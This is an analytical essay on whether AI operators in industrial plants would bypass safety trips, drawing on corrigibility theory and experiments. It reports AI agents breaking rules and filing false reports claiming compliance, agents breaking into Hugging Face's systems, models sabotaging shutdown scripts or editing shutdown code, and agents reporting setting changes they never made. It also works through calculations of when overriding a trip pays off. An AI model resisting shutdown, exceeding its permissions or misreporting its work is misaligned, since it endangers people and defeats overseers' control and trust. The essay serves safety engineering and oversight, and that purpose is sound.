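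The reasons models wrote down during violations in *Unfinished-Bench* were mostly about the task. They mentioned the user's goal in 83% of the sample. In 23%, the model argued that the software allowed the action, and in 20% it assumed that the software would block anything wrong. That last assumption is risky in a plant, because an AI operator that expects the safety system to refuse unsafe commands may be more willing to try one, while the bypass command's designers may have relied on the operator to know when not to use it.

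Many of the models' final reports would have misled the person who had assigned the work. The table covers the same 178 violations.

| What the final report did | Violations |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the model had followed the rule | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation without justifying it | 24 |
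| Left it out altogether | 2 |

In 111 of the 178 reports (62%), the agent did not admit the violation. Two of these reports left it out completely, 49 described the action without acknowledging that it broke a rule, and 60 made false claims. A supervisor who knew the rule might have spotted the problem in the 49 reports that described the action, but the false claims would have been harder to catch. In one case, gpt-oss-120b published a status notice without the required approval, sending it to more than 6,000 email subscribers, and then reported that the notice was still a draft.

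The models that broke rules most often also tended to be less open about it, so a plant that relied on an AI operator's own reports would learn least from the operators that most needed monitoring. The sample contains only violations that appeared under persistence, so the proportions may differ for other violations.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Persistence also played a part in a real incident. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

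METR published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seem to have acted mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

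Lee and colleagues also note from OpenAI's report that OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and they turned increasingly to forbidden methods when they could not solve a task.

An AI operator scored on uptime could also face an impossible task if a fault left no safe way to keep the plant running. But the agents' assignment at OpenAI included hacking, though not of this target, and an AI operator's assignment would be very different. METR's interpretation of the motive is still relevant, because an AI that investigates how its score works might discover that the score counts trips but does not measure danger, which would make specification gaming possible.

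### Large differences between models, and a missing experiment

Hardly any of the models in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules at close to the average rate. Without persistence, six of the 12 models broke rules in documents in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. With persistence, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

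A general reluctance to act does not fully explain the low rates. The researchers also gave each model versions of the tasks in which the same action was permitted. GLM 5.3 took the action in 94.3% of these, more than any other model, so it evidently distinguished cases where the action was allowed from those where it was not. But gpt-oss-20b often failed to use the work software at all, so some of its apparent compliance may have been a failure to do the task.

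Model size does not explain the differences either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b broke more rules than gpt-oss-20b, but the largest Qwen model broke fewer than a much smaller one. Differences in training are a more likely cause, though neither study varied the training to test this. Results also depend on the test. gpt-oss-120b broke the rules in 36.2% of runs in Li and colleagues' tests, less than half its rate for document rules under persistence in the other study. Plant managers choosing an AI operator could reasonably reject models that do badly on either test, but a good result on one would not show that a model is safe to run a plant.

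None of the four studies gave an AI operator a production target that it could meet by using a working trip bypass. Vyas and Mercangöz were testing whether models could recover from faults, so they kept the interlocks out of the models' reach, as a well-designed plant would. The nuclear simulation denies bypasses under fixed rules. The other two studies include controls that a model can get round, but mainly in tasks involving files, payments and messages.

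The chemical plant simulation would be a good place to run the missing experiment. Researchers could give the models a bypass command and a rule for when it is permitted, and make some of the trips spurious. They could then tell the models to maximize the plant's income and vary where the rule appears.

They would also have to change how the simulation calculates income. At present, the charge for a plant stop is the same whether the model lets an interlock shut the plant down or bypasses the trip and wrecks the reactor.

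## Would an AI that accepts shutdown also accept a trip?

Researchers have long studied the related question of whether an AI would let people switch it off. They call the right disposition corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) defines a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and lists four minimum requirements. The second column of the table applies each requirement to a trip.

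| What a corrigible AI does | What this would mean for a trip |
|---|---|
| Tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off | Very little, unless the trip also stops the AI |
| Does not manipulate or deceive them | Tells staff truthfully why a trip fired and whether anything is bypassed |
| Tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports them | Reports a stuck valve, a faulty sensor or a bypass left on after a test |
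| Preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself | Keeps trips working when it retunes a controller or passes control to another program |

The third row matters most in a plant. An AI operator that merely accepted shutdown would have no reason to mention a trip left in the test position, as at Foord's gas plant, but a fully corrigible one would report it.

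Much of the later work leaves out repair. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks only that an AI shut down when someone presses a button, leave the button alone and otherwise do its job well. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also omits repair. Both have good reasons for simplifying, but repair is the part of the problem closest to the routine maintenance of safety trips.

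### How a trip differs from an order

A trip is automatic, so an AI trained to do what people tell it receives no instruction when the plant trips. The trip may also stop the plant but leave the AI running, still able to use the controls while its score falls.

An order to shut down is binding even when the reasons for it are poor, because the person giving it has the authority to do so. A trip matters only because of the danger it is meant to detect, so if the AI concludes that the trip is wrong and there is no danger, it may find no reason to let the trip act.

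An AI could therefore obey every human order and still defeat a trip. Suppose an AI operator running a compressor overnight decides that a vibration sensor has come loose, and raises the trip limit to keep the machine running. The compressor runs all night without the trip's protection. In the morning a manager tells the AI to shut down, and it does so at once.

The plant could instruct the AI to treat every trip as an order from the manager. That would help, but it would depend on how well the AI follows written rules under pressure to produce, which some models do badly.

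### The off-switch game, played with a trip

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models shutdown as a game between a robot and a person. The robot wants to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action it is considering would be. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which has a value of zero; or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch.

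Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 5, or 4.5, on average. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 9.5 if that person always stops the bad action and never stops the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a person who always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

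The result depends on the link between the button and the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2.25, and the robot would do better by disabling the switch. A robot that is certain of the action's value also gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

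A trip falls somewhere between the perfect overseer and the lightning. Keep the same numbers, so that continuing a run is worth +10 if the plant is safe and −100 if it is in danger, and stopping is worth zero. An AI that overrides every trip gets 4.5. Now suppose the trip misses 1% of real dangers and falsely stops a share f of safe runs. Obeying it is worth

0.95 × (1 − f) × 10 − 0.05 × 0.01 × 100 = 9.5 × (1 − f) − 0.05

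This is more than 4.5 as long as f is below about 52%, so a trip could stop half of all safe runs and still be worth obeying.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the objective ignores the −100 and counts a dangerous run as zero.

| Choice | Value if the objective counts the −100 | Value if it ignores the −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Override every trip | 4.50 | 9.50 |
| Obey a trip that stops 2% of safe runs | 9.26 | 9.31 |
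| Obey a trip that stops 10% of safe runs | 8.50 | 8.55 |
| Obey a trip that stops 52% of safe runs | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| Obey a trip that stops 70% of safe runs | 2.80 | 2.85 |

If the AI's objective leaves out the loss, obeying a trip is never better than overriding it, and is only as good if the trip makes no false stops. The AI would treat a trip like the lightning, as an event that reduces production and is otherwise unrelated to its score.

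In the off-switch game, the robot's doubt about its own objective is supposed to give it an incentive to accept shutdown. The person may press the button because the objective has left something out, and the robot can learn from the press. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

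A trip gives the AI even less help in finding such an error, because a high-pressure trip carries information only about pressure, not about what people value. An AI that doubted its objective might still reason that engineers would not have set a trip at 4.0 bar unless exceeding 4.0 bar was bad. But designers would have to build in that doubt, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants is more willing to wait but less useful. They also find that the loss of value grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

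### What a separate sensor adds

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model is limited because the robot learns about the action only from the person's decision. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. An AI operator has many such sources, since it reads instruments all over the plant.

Suppose the trip stops 10% of safe runs. When it fires, the chance of real danger is about 34%, and stopping is the better choice whenever that chance is above one in 11, or about 9%. But if the AI's other readings are six times as likely in a false trip as in a real one, the chance of danger falls to about 8%. Overriding this trip then raises the score, even though the objective counts the whole loss. The off-switch game does not rule out this kind of selective bypass.

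*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, studies what happens when a person and an AI have different information. In one example, an AI writes code to delete files on a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. Asking permission every time earns an average of 1 point, while the best plan earns 1.75. Under that plan, the AI runs old-style code without asking, because the worst it can do is fail harmlessly, and asks only about new-style code, which can crash an old system. The AI therefore skips the check half the time, even though it shares the user's goals and the user makes no mistakes.

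They also prove that if the AI already has all the information the person has, the two can do as well as possible without the AI ever deferring. Similarly, if a trip uses a sensor that the AI also reads, the AI learns nothing new when the trip fires, and has no reason to give way if it trusts its own judgment. A trip with its own sensor supplies information the AI lacks, which is a reason to use separate sensors in addition to the protection they give against a shared fault. This reason would be weaker if the plant copied the trip's readings to the AI, although those readings could also help the AI recognize a real danger.

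### Making an AI indifferent to trips

Another approach is to make the AI indifferent to being interrupted. Soares and colleagues examine an AI with one objective for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down once someone presses a shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the AI gains by preventing the press. If it is too high, the AI gains by causing the press, and it might do something harmful on purpose so that its programmers press the button. The AI has no reason to cause or prevent the press only when the two objectives offer the same value.

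In a plant, this would mean crediting the AI operator for the production lost in a trip. If that loss is $22,000, as in the earlier example, a credit of exactly that amount would remove the AI's gain from disabling the trip. It would also remove the gain from running the plant steadily enough to avoid trips, which the owner wants the AI to do. With a credit of $25,000, the AI would gain $3,000 from each trip it provoked. An indifferent AI would also have no reason to report a broken trip, so it would lack the third part of corrigibility.

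In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong study AI systems that learn from experience. If interruptions reduce an AI's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the button used to interrupt it. They call an AI safely interruptible if it will not learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. They prove that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property, and that Sarsa, another common method, needs only a small change.

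Sarsa and Q-learning treat an interrupted step differently. Suppose an AI reaches a state where its best action is worth 10, but half the time an operator steps in and forces an action worth 2. Sarsa learns from the actions that follow, including the forced ones, so it values the state at about 6, which gives the AI a reason to avoid states where people interrupt it. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow, so it still values the state at 10.

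A brief interlock that forces one valve for a few seconds resembles this kind of interruption, but a full trip does not, because it changes the plant as well as the AI's next action and stops production for hours, whatever the AI does. Q-learning would record that loss just as Sarsa would, and both would learn to avoid trips by whatever means they had. Designers could delete the hours after each trip from the training data, but then the AI would not learn that running the plant carelessly causes trips.

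### Thornley's theorems and proposal

Thornley proves three theorems about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The first theorem has six conditions, most of which require ordinary consistency. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and it must prefer a higher chance of a better outcome. A less obvious condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it interfered with the button. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome in which it is pressed will reliably try to cause a press.

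The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference. For example, an agent that looks for facts might be able to discover between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. That gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, and the agent can be neutral about at most six. Under the third theorem, which concerns patience, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

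The reasoning about shutdown depends on which outcome the agent prefers, so it also applies to a trip that stops the plant. An AI operator that expects a higher score with the plant running, and has no objection to tampering itself, will prevent the trip if it can. A patient one would accept lower output now to find a way around a trip it expected later. An AI that gives accidents their full weight could prefer a trip to the accident it prevents, as in the off-switch example, and would then not interfere with the trip.

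One of two obvious remedies Thornley considers is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. He thinks this can be only part of a solution, because nobody can yet tell whether an agent has learned to dislike tampering in general or only the methods it encountered in training, or whether the dislike would hold when the stakes were higher. An AI operator trained never to change a trip limit might still postpone the trip's tests.

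The other remedy is to make the agent impatient, so that it will not give up much now to avoid a shutdown later. This could backfire in a plant, because such an AI would also give less weight to future accidents.

His own proposal drops a condition called completeness, which requires an agent comparing any two options to prefer one or regard them as exactly equal. In the later version that Thorstad describes, the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length, a rule known as POST. It tries to do as well as possible in either a short life or a long one, but chooses between the two lengths at random, so it has no reason to resist shutdown. In 2026, Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both neutrality and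 usefulness.

This solution could leave trips unprotected. A trip that stops the plant but leaves the AI running does not shorten the AI's life. POST allows the AI to have any preference between two lives of the same length, including a preference for the one in which the plant kept running. Such an AI could accept its own shutdown with complete neutrality and still disable a trip to protect production. Designers could instead define length as the plant's running time, but the AI would then be indifferent to how long the plant runs, which would make it unsuitable for an owner who wants production.

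### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested 13 language models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a list of simple problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut the computer down. Some models sabotaged the script and carried on. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some sabotaged it in up to 97% of trials.

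Thorstad reports that with no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

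Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message. A plant would naturally put a permanent rule about trips there.

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a demonstration in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the robot down on its next action. When the model detected through the robot's camera that someone had pressed the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, such as by editing the shutdown code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the real robot behaved differently from the simulated one, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Telling the model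 to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not end it.

The robot dog comes closest to a plant whose trip logic sits in the control system, because although the button worked, the shutdown also depended on software that the model could change.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. Its researchers recreated the Palisade set-up and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. They counted anything other than going straight to shutdown as non-compliance, a stricter test than Palisade's. They then changed the instructions.

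| What the model was told | Immediate compliance in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The clearer wording also stopped o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, from resisting. All three models always complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with wording based on Google DeepMind's.

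Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to finish their task and could not tell which instruction took priority. It found no strong evidence of a drive to survive, but does not rule one out. It also does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Even 1,000 successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

This explanation is reassuring for most purposes, but it makes the experiments more relevant to trips. A trip interrupts the job, so an AI that resists shutdown because it wants to finish the job has the same reason to resist a trip. If it resisted shutdown only to preserve itself, it would have no reason to resist a trip that left it running.

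Readers debated this distinction in the comments on the post. One said theorists had predicted that an AI would avoid shutdown to complete a task, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning for now. If so, developers would have to forbid each harmful shortcut separately. One of the researchers replied that the results show a model following instructions and reasoning about one task, and give no extra evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. Under either interpretation, an AI operator could bypass a safety trip.

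In 89% of the trials where Gemini was told to comply with shutdown but did not, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle it had to solve. A plant operator who suspects that a trip is spurious has a similar doubt, usually with better grounds.

Stating clear priorities takes little effort, so a plant should do it. This is harder for trips than for shutdown, because plants need some bypasses for testing and start-up. The clear rule "never interfere with a trip" therefore needs an exception for approved procedures, which leaves the AI to judge whether the exception applies.

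### Thorstad's objections

In June 2026, Thorstad argued that neither the theory nor the evidence supports the strongest claims about shutdown. These hold that it is hard to build a capable AI that would let people shut it down when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Bypassing a safety trip is much less serious, so only some of his objections apply to plants.

He begins with the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running. He replies that an AI may have many goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting shutdown. This reply is fair for an AI operator whose training has given it such goals, but it doesn't apply to a conventional controller whose only objective is production.

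Thorstad argues, against Thornley, that a request to shut down changes the situation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that receives an urgent request to shut down should raise its estimate of the danger, and if it cares about people's wishes, it has a further reason to comply. Thornley had already argued that an AI that always does what people want would solve the problem, but that nobody knows how to build one reliably. Thorstad answers that an AI can fall well short of always doing what people want and still heed an emphatic warning of disaster.

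A trip provides much less of what this reply depends on, because nobody makes a request, explains the reason or expresses alarm. The AI gets some evidence of danger, but past spurious trips may have taught it to discount that evidence.

Thorstad also rejects a theorem by the AI researchers Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any objective consistent with its training. He thinks modern models learn general ideas and apply them to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake would probably not steal an albino one either. If he is right, a language model that has learned to honor shutdown requests might also accept trips. The same reasoning would not apply to a small controller trained on one simulated distillation column, because such a controller has no general idea of a safeguard.

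He objects that the task involved no serious harm, that a single study of a single task supports only narrow conclusions, that most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, and that Google DeepMind's wording eliminated the resistance in the models it tested. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results. But a plant owner has a narrower decision to make, about one model in one job, and would care a great deal if that model resisted as Grok 4 did. The robot dog experiment also adds a second task, though a small one.

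The remaining objection is that an agent trained to be neutral about the length of its life will pass up large gains that need more time. If a short life yields one coin and a long one yields two, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect two. If the long life yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages about 50. Thorstad says the loss can grow without limit, and notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem.

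This is a strong objection to using POST to train AI operators, but a much weaker one to simply obeying trips. In the earlier plant example, an AI that let every trip act would cost the plant $44,000 a year in spurious trips but avoid an expected accident loss of about $1 million.

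## Keeping the bypass physically out of the AI's reach

Plant owners cannot yet rely on training or instructions to keep an AI operator from bypassing a trip, but they can build the plant so that the AI has no way to do it. Under human-only bypass authority, only a person on site can disable a trip, and only by hand. If the equipment enforces this rule, the AI's objective and skill matter much less.

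### The equipment

The trip needs its own sensors, logic, and valve or breaker. The bypass is a key switch in a locked cabinet. In a de-energize-to-trip circuit, current holds the valve open, and the trip cuts that current by opening a contact. Turning the key closes a second contact wired in parallel, so the current keeps flowing even if the trip contact opens. No computer is part of this circuit, so no command can close the bypass contact. If a bypass wire breaks, the trip works again.

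Programmable safety logic needs more care, because the key switch usually just sends a signal to a program, which then permits the bypass. In some plants, one key permits bypasses for all trips, and staff use a screen to choose which trip to bypass. An AI operator with access to that screen could bypass one trip while a technician had the key turned to repair another. Giving each trip its own switch prevents this.

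The AI can still read the safety system's sensors through a one-way link, which helps it spot faults. The link has only a light transmitter at the safety system's end and only a receiver at the other, so no message can travel back. The NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft for American reactors, lists this kind of hardware device as one acceptable way to control access to safety equipment.

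Plants also have to block some less obvious ways for the AI to bypass a trip. Many modern sensors accept new settings over their signal wires, so technicians should set the write-protect switch on each one. The computer that engineers use to program the safety logic should stay off the plant network.

A timer in the safety logic ends the bypass after a set period, even if everyone has forgotten it. A spare contact on the key switch lights a lamp in the control room through its own wire, so the AI can't turn the lamp off by writing to the displays or the log.

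The NRC describes similar features for safety injection tanks, which supply water to a reactor's core in an emergency. Staff sometimes need to close the valve on a tank for a short time. The control room displays the valve's position and has a separate alarm, triggered by a sensor on the valve, that sounds whenever the valve is not fully open. If the reactor needs the water, the safety injection signal overrides the bypass and opens the valve.

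### One bypass, from request to removal

Deshpande gives the example of a gasoline tank that could overfill and catch fire, killing one person. A high-level trip closes the valve on the filling line. Suppose the trip's level sensor fails and stops a delivery at a plant that follows the Port Arthur refinery's procedure but has added the key switch, lamp and timer.

The control-room operator first has to establish that the sensor has failed and the tank is not full. The AI operator may suggest this, but someone must confirm it by other means, such as measuring the level by hand. The control-room operator then fills in the bypass form with the instrument, the reason, the repair order and the equipment affected, and notes whether the bypass would leave anything without pressure relief.

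The operator next looks up the trip in the refinery's database, which lists the consequences of an accident, the other protections and the extra precautions needed during a bypass. For the tank, staff must check that the gasoline is going to the right place and that the whole delivery will fit. They must also watch the level throughout and compare it with the flow.

Once the shift supervisor has signed the form, the key-holder takes the key to the cabinet, checks the label against the form and turns the switch. The lamp comes on, the timer starts, and filling resumes.

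Comparing the level with the flow now partly replaces the trip. If gasoline enters at 200 cubic metres an hour and the tank's floor area is 400 square metres, the level should rise by 0.5 metres an hour. If it rises by only 0.2 metres, either the remaining gauge is wrong or the gasoline is going somewhere else, and the operator should stop filling.

When the technician has replaced and tested the sensor, the key-holder turns the switch back, checks that the lamp has gone out and returns the key. The operator records the removal of the bypass and tells the next shift. If the repair takes longer than the permitted 60 hours, the timer restores the trip. The faulty sensor then stops the filling again, and someone has to decide whether to authorize more time.

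Much of the safety comes from the time limit. Deshpande assumes that gasoline goes into the wrong tank about once in ten years. If such mistakes occur at random, the chance of one during a 60-hour bypass is about 1 in 1,500. If staff forgot to remove the bypass for a year, the chance would be about 1 in 10. But a limit that staff find too short can lead them to use another switch, as it did at Rotterdam, so the timer should allow enough time for a realistic repair and cover every means of bypassing the trip.

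### What standards and guidance require

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires plants to authorize and record bypasses, make operators aware of them and set a maximum duration. A plant may keep running during a bypass only if other measures reduce the risk enough. Deshpande argues that a bypass procedure alone does not satisfy the standard if staff lack information about those measures, the possible consequences and the other protections. The refinery built its database to give staff this information.

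The standard lets a plant protect a bypass with a password instead of a key. A password may be adequate when only people operate the plant, but an AI operator might obtain it or use an account that is already logged in.

IEEE 603, the main American standard for nuclear safety systems, is stricter about what happens during a bypass. If a plant needs a bypass in some operating conditions, such as start-up, the safety system must prevent staff from using it in other conditions. If conditions change so that the bypass is no longer permitted, the system must remove it, restore the permitted conditions or carry out the protective action. When staff bypass part of the system for maintenance, the rest must still be able to protect the plant.

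The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to assume that equipment outside the safety system either works or fails, whichever would hamper the safety system. They also assume one random failure inside the safety system, which must still do its job. This approach is sensible for an AI operator because the designers don't have to predict how it will behave.

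The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.47 covers how to show operators that a safety system is bypassed. Bagchi, Gupta and Mandava (1985) explain in *The Design Of A Bypassed And Inoperable Status Monitoring System* that the indication must be automatic and must cover the protection system, its supporting systems and the equipment it operates. Closing the cooling-water supply to an emergency pump should therefore appear on the display, even if nobody has touched the pump's trip logic.

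A rule quoted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires "automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems". NRC guides, by contrast, describe acceptable methods and are not binding. IEEE 603 allows the display of this status to be outside the safety system, but a plant with an AI operator should put it where the AI cannot change it.

Under the NRC's 2025 draft, a safety system should also give the same output whenever it receives the same inputs in the same conditions. CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into language models, so these models would be a poor fit for the trip logic itself.

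In its December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants, CISA lists bypassing safety processes as a risk and states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the safety of the physical plant. It advises caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA recommends safety limits or independent sensor readings that bring in a person. It also wants plants to be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control.

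The guidance is voluntary and covers many kinds of plant, so it does not specify a key switch or state who may bypass a trip. Laws on AI are unlikely to settle these details soon. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements for stopping an AI system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation could resume.

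### Limits written in software

Software can also restrict what an AI operator changes. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents adjust a real plant that dries air for a test chamber at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Every command passed through a single program. It checked, in order:

- whether the agent was allowed to change that setting
- whether the value was within its permitted range
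- whether a person had recently changed anything
- whether the change was too large or came too soon after the last one.

If a command passed, the program made the change and read the value back. It recorded every command, including those it blocked.

In 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands to this program, which blocked 25. Fifteen of the blocked commands named a setting the agent was not allowed to change, nine would have exceeded a limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents reached the target in 12 runs, and no setting changed except through the program.

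Joo and Kim told the agents their goal but left them to discover the limits by trial, so these figures don't measure defiance. Eleven of the blocked commands were for the chilled-water target, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the setting the agent was allowed to use. An AI operator that tries every relevant control would probably try a trip bypass too, if it had access to one.

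The program controlled only what the agents did. In one past incident in the plant's records, a series of setting changes came from outside the agents' server, so there was at least one other way to reach the controller.

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), Du, Yin and colleagues at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, recommend placing a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a chosen list of values and write only to the channels its task requires. The agent cannot remove this restriction by changing its own code or running a different program.

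Du and colleagues would treat the agent as a fallible operator and leave the existing machine protection in charge. They also warn that an agent's memory of an approval must not replace the official record. Under that rule, an AI plant operator could not renew a bypass just because it remembered a supervisor approving the last one.

| Barrier | What it stops | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
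| Single checked write path | Forbidden settings, values out of range, and changes that are too large or too frequent | Another connection to the controller, or a change to the checking program |
| Control-layer gateway | Writes to any channel that the task does not need, whichever program sends them | An error in the list of channels, or access to the gateway's configuration |
| Hardwired key switch | Any attempt to bypass the trip by command | A person who turns the key, or a key left in the wrong position |

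The software barriers cover far more of the plant, and staff can adjust them for each task, but an AI that gained the same access could change them too. A hardwired switch protects only one trip, but it has no settings to change and no software flaws to exploit. A plant can use software limits for ordinary control and reserve hardwired switches for its trips.

### Triton

The best-known real test of a physical key was a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers used malicious software now called Triton to target the Schneider Electric safety controllers that operated the plant's trips. Each controller had a key switch with one position for normal running and another that let engineers change its program. Staff had left the keys in the programming position, against the manufacturer's advice, so the attackers could reprogram the controllers over the network.

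The attack came to light because some controllers detected an internal fault in August and shut down part of the plant. An earlier shutdown in June had looked like an equipment failure. Nobody was hurt, and the attackers probably did not mean to cause either shutdown. The process was not in danger either time, so an operator looking only at pressures and temperatures would have called both trips spurious. Yet these trips were the main visible sign that someone had tampered with the safety system.

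People carried out the attack, so it isn't evidence of what an AI operator would choose to do, but it shows that a key switch gives little protection if nobody checks its position. A switch that releases its key only in the running position would help, because a supervisor who saw an empty key hook would know that a controller was open to changes. An alarm wired to the switch would give the same warning in the control room.

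These controllers used software to read the key's position, and US government analysts found that Triton, once installed, could work with the key in any position. A switch that physically breaks the programming connection does not have this weakness.

### What a locked bypass leaves open

An AI operator can make a plant more dangerous without bypassing anything. In the earlier example, running closer to the limit and testing the trip less often made missed demands about 12 times as frequent. A key switch would not prevent either change, so software limits are more useful. If the trip acts at 4.0 bar, software that checks the AI's commands could reject any pressure target above 3.5 bar, so that staff keep the ten minutes they have to respond to a typical fault. A separate program could raise an alarm when a test is overdue, and the AI should not have permission to change the test date.

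The key-holder also needs accurate information, some of which may come from the AI. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, an agent reported changes it had not made. In one run, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant. It blamed the plant when it saw that the setting had not moved.

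A similar false report about the gasoline tank could lead someone to bypass a trip responding to a real overfill. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. For the tank, the form could require a level reading from a gauge that the AI cannot alter and the name of the person who read it. Even with good information, the key-holder may face pressure to turn the key.

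### What the barrier costs, and how voting reduces it

After a false trip, the plant stays down while someone confirms the fault, obtains approval and walks to the cabinet. In Foord's story, downtime costs £20,000 an hour, so an extra 90 minutes would cost £30,000. At an unstaffed site, travelling to the cabinet may take longer than the repair. The cabinet should be in a protected room so that nobody has to approach failing equipment to reach it.

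The plant also gives up the money the AI could save by correctly overriding false trips, which is at most $44,000 a year in the earlier example. Wrongly overriding one real demand would cost, on average, more than 220 years of those savings. The barrier is cheap on these figures, but it would cost more at a plant with frequent false trips or very expensive stops.

Two-out-of-three voting reduces the cost by preventing many false trips. If one sensor gives a false signal, the system only registers a disagreement with the other two, and staff can repair the fault while the plant runs. A false trip occurs only if a second sensor also gives a false signal before the repair is finished.

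Suppose faults in a single sensor cause 1.5 of the example's two spurious trips a year, and other problems, such as a lost air supply, cause the other 0.5. The plant then installs three such sensors with two-out-of-three voting, and staff repair each fault within a day. Separate faults in two sensors will overlap about once in 27 years. If one fault in 20 affects all three sensors together, such faults will cause a spurious trip about once in 13 years. With the 0.5 trips a year from other problems, which voting does not affect, the total falls to about 0.6 a year.

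| | One sensor | Two-out-of-three voting |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious trips a year | 2 | 0.6 |
| Most that an AI could save by overriding them | $44,000 a year | $13,200 a year |
| Share of real demands it could misjudge and still gain | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Share of accident losses its objective must count to make a blanket bypass unprofitable | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Share of trips that are real | 1 in 21 | 1 in 7 |

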